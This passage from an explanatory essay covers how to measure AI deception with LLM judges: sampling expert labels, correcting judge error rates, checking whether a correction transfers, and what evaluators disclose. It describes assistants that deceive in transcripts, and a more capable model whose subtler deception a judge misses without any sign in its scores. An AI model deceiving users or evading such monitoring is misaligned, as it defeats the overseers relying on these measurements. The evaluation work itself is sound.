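She can also use expert time more efficiently. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends first using automatic scores to organize a simple human sample, then adding more complicated corrections only if they improve the result enough to be worthwhile. For instance, she could group the transcripts by the judge's score, have experts read a random sample from each group, and weight the results by group size. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) accepts that model ratings may replace human ones when the stakes are low and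 the thing being measured is well defined, but treats expert ratings as the standard in safety and mental health.

The harder objection is that an anchor from familiar cases may not apply to new ones. Huang, Wu and Wang assume that the new question comes from the same source as the old ones. Their results show that a school would be badly overconfident about mathematics questions if it used GPT-4o's value of 58 from opinion surveys.

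Labeling a random sample of the new transcripts solves this problem for the judge, but an evaluator may want to reuse old labels for each new model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a correction that can allow for some changes because it relies on the judge's separate error rates for deceptive and honest transcripts instead of its average error. In the earlier example, the judge caught 60% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flagged 1.25% of honest ones. If a new assistant deceives in 40% of transcripts and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge will flag about 25%. Adding the old average error of 7 points gives 32%, while calculating backward from the error rates gives the correct 40%.

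But if the new assistant's deception is also subtler and the judge catches only 30% of it, the judge will flag about 13%, and the same calculation will give 20%. No one could tell from the judge's scores that its error rates had changed. This is the risk when a more capable model replaces the one the experts studied.

An evaluator can test how well an anchor transfers by leaving out a whole category of labeled cases. She could calculate the correction from hospitals and warehouses, apply it to sales offices, and check whether the corrected results match the experts' labels there. Success would support using the correction in another ordinary workplace, but it would be weak evidence that the correction works for a kind of deception no expert has yet seen.

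### What should evaluators disclose?

Readers can't judge the shared bias unless they know which model did what. Evaluators should name the exact model used in each role, give the prompts and settings, and disclose any known links between the models, such as a common developer. They should also report the number of different generators and judges alongside the number of scenarios, and give separate results for each generator and judge.

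For human labels, Arawjo recommends disclosing who the raters were, how well they agreed, how the evaluator sampled the items, and whether those items were kept separate from the data used to build the judge. The evaluator should also report the squared correlation between judge and human scores, the corrected estimate, and the effective sample size.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of AI agents that review code, discloses its limits well. The paper acknowledges that it can't distinguish the faults of one model family from those of model judges in general, because every agent and judge came from that family. It also discloses that people scored only 15 of the 54 code directories, while a model calibrated on the human scores labeled the other 39. Agreement with the model's labels is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

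The evaluator with 100 scenarios could make her result much more informative by adding a few sentences: "One model wrote all the scenarios and another scored them. The margin of 0.2 accounts for which scenarios the generator happened to produce, but not for errors common to all of them. No human labels or real conversations were available to estimate those errors."
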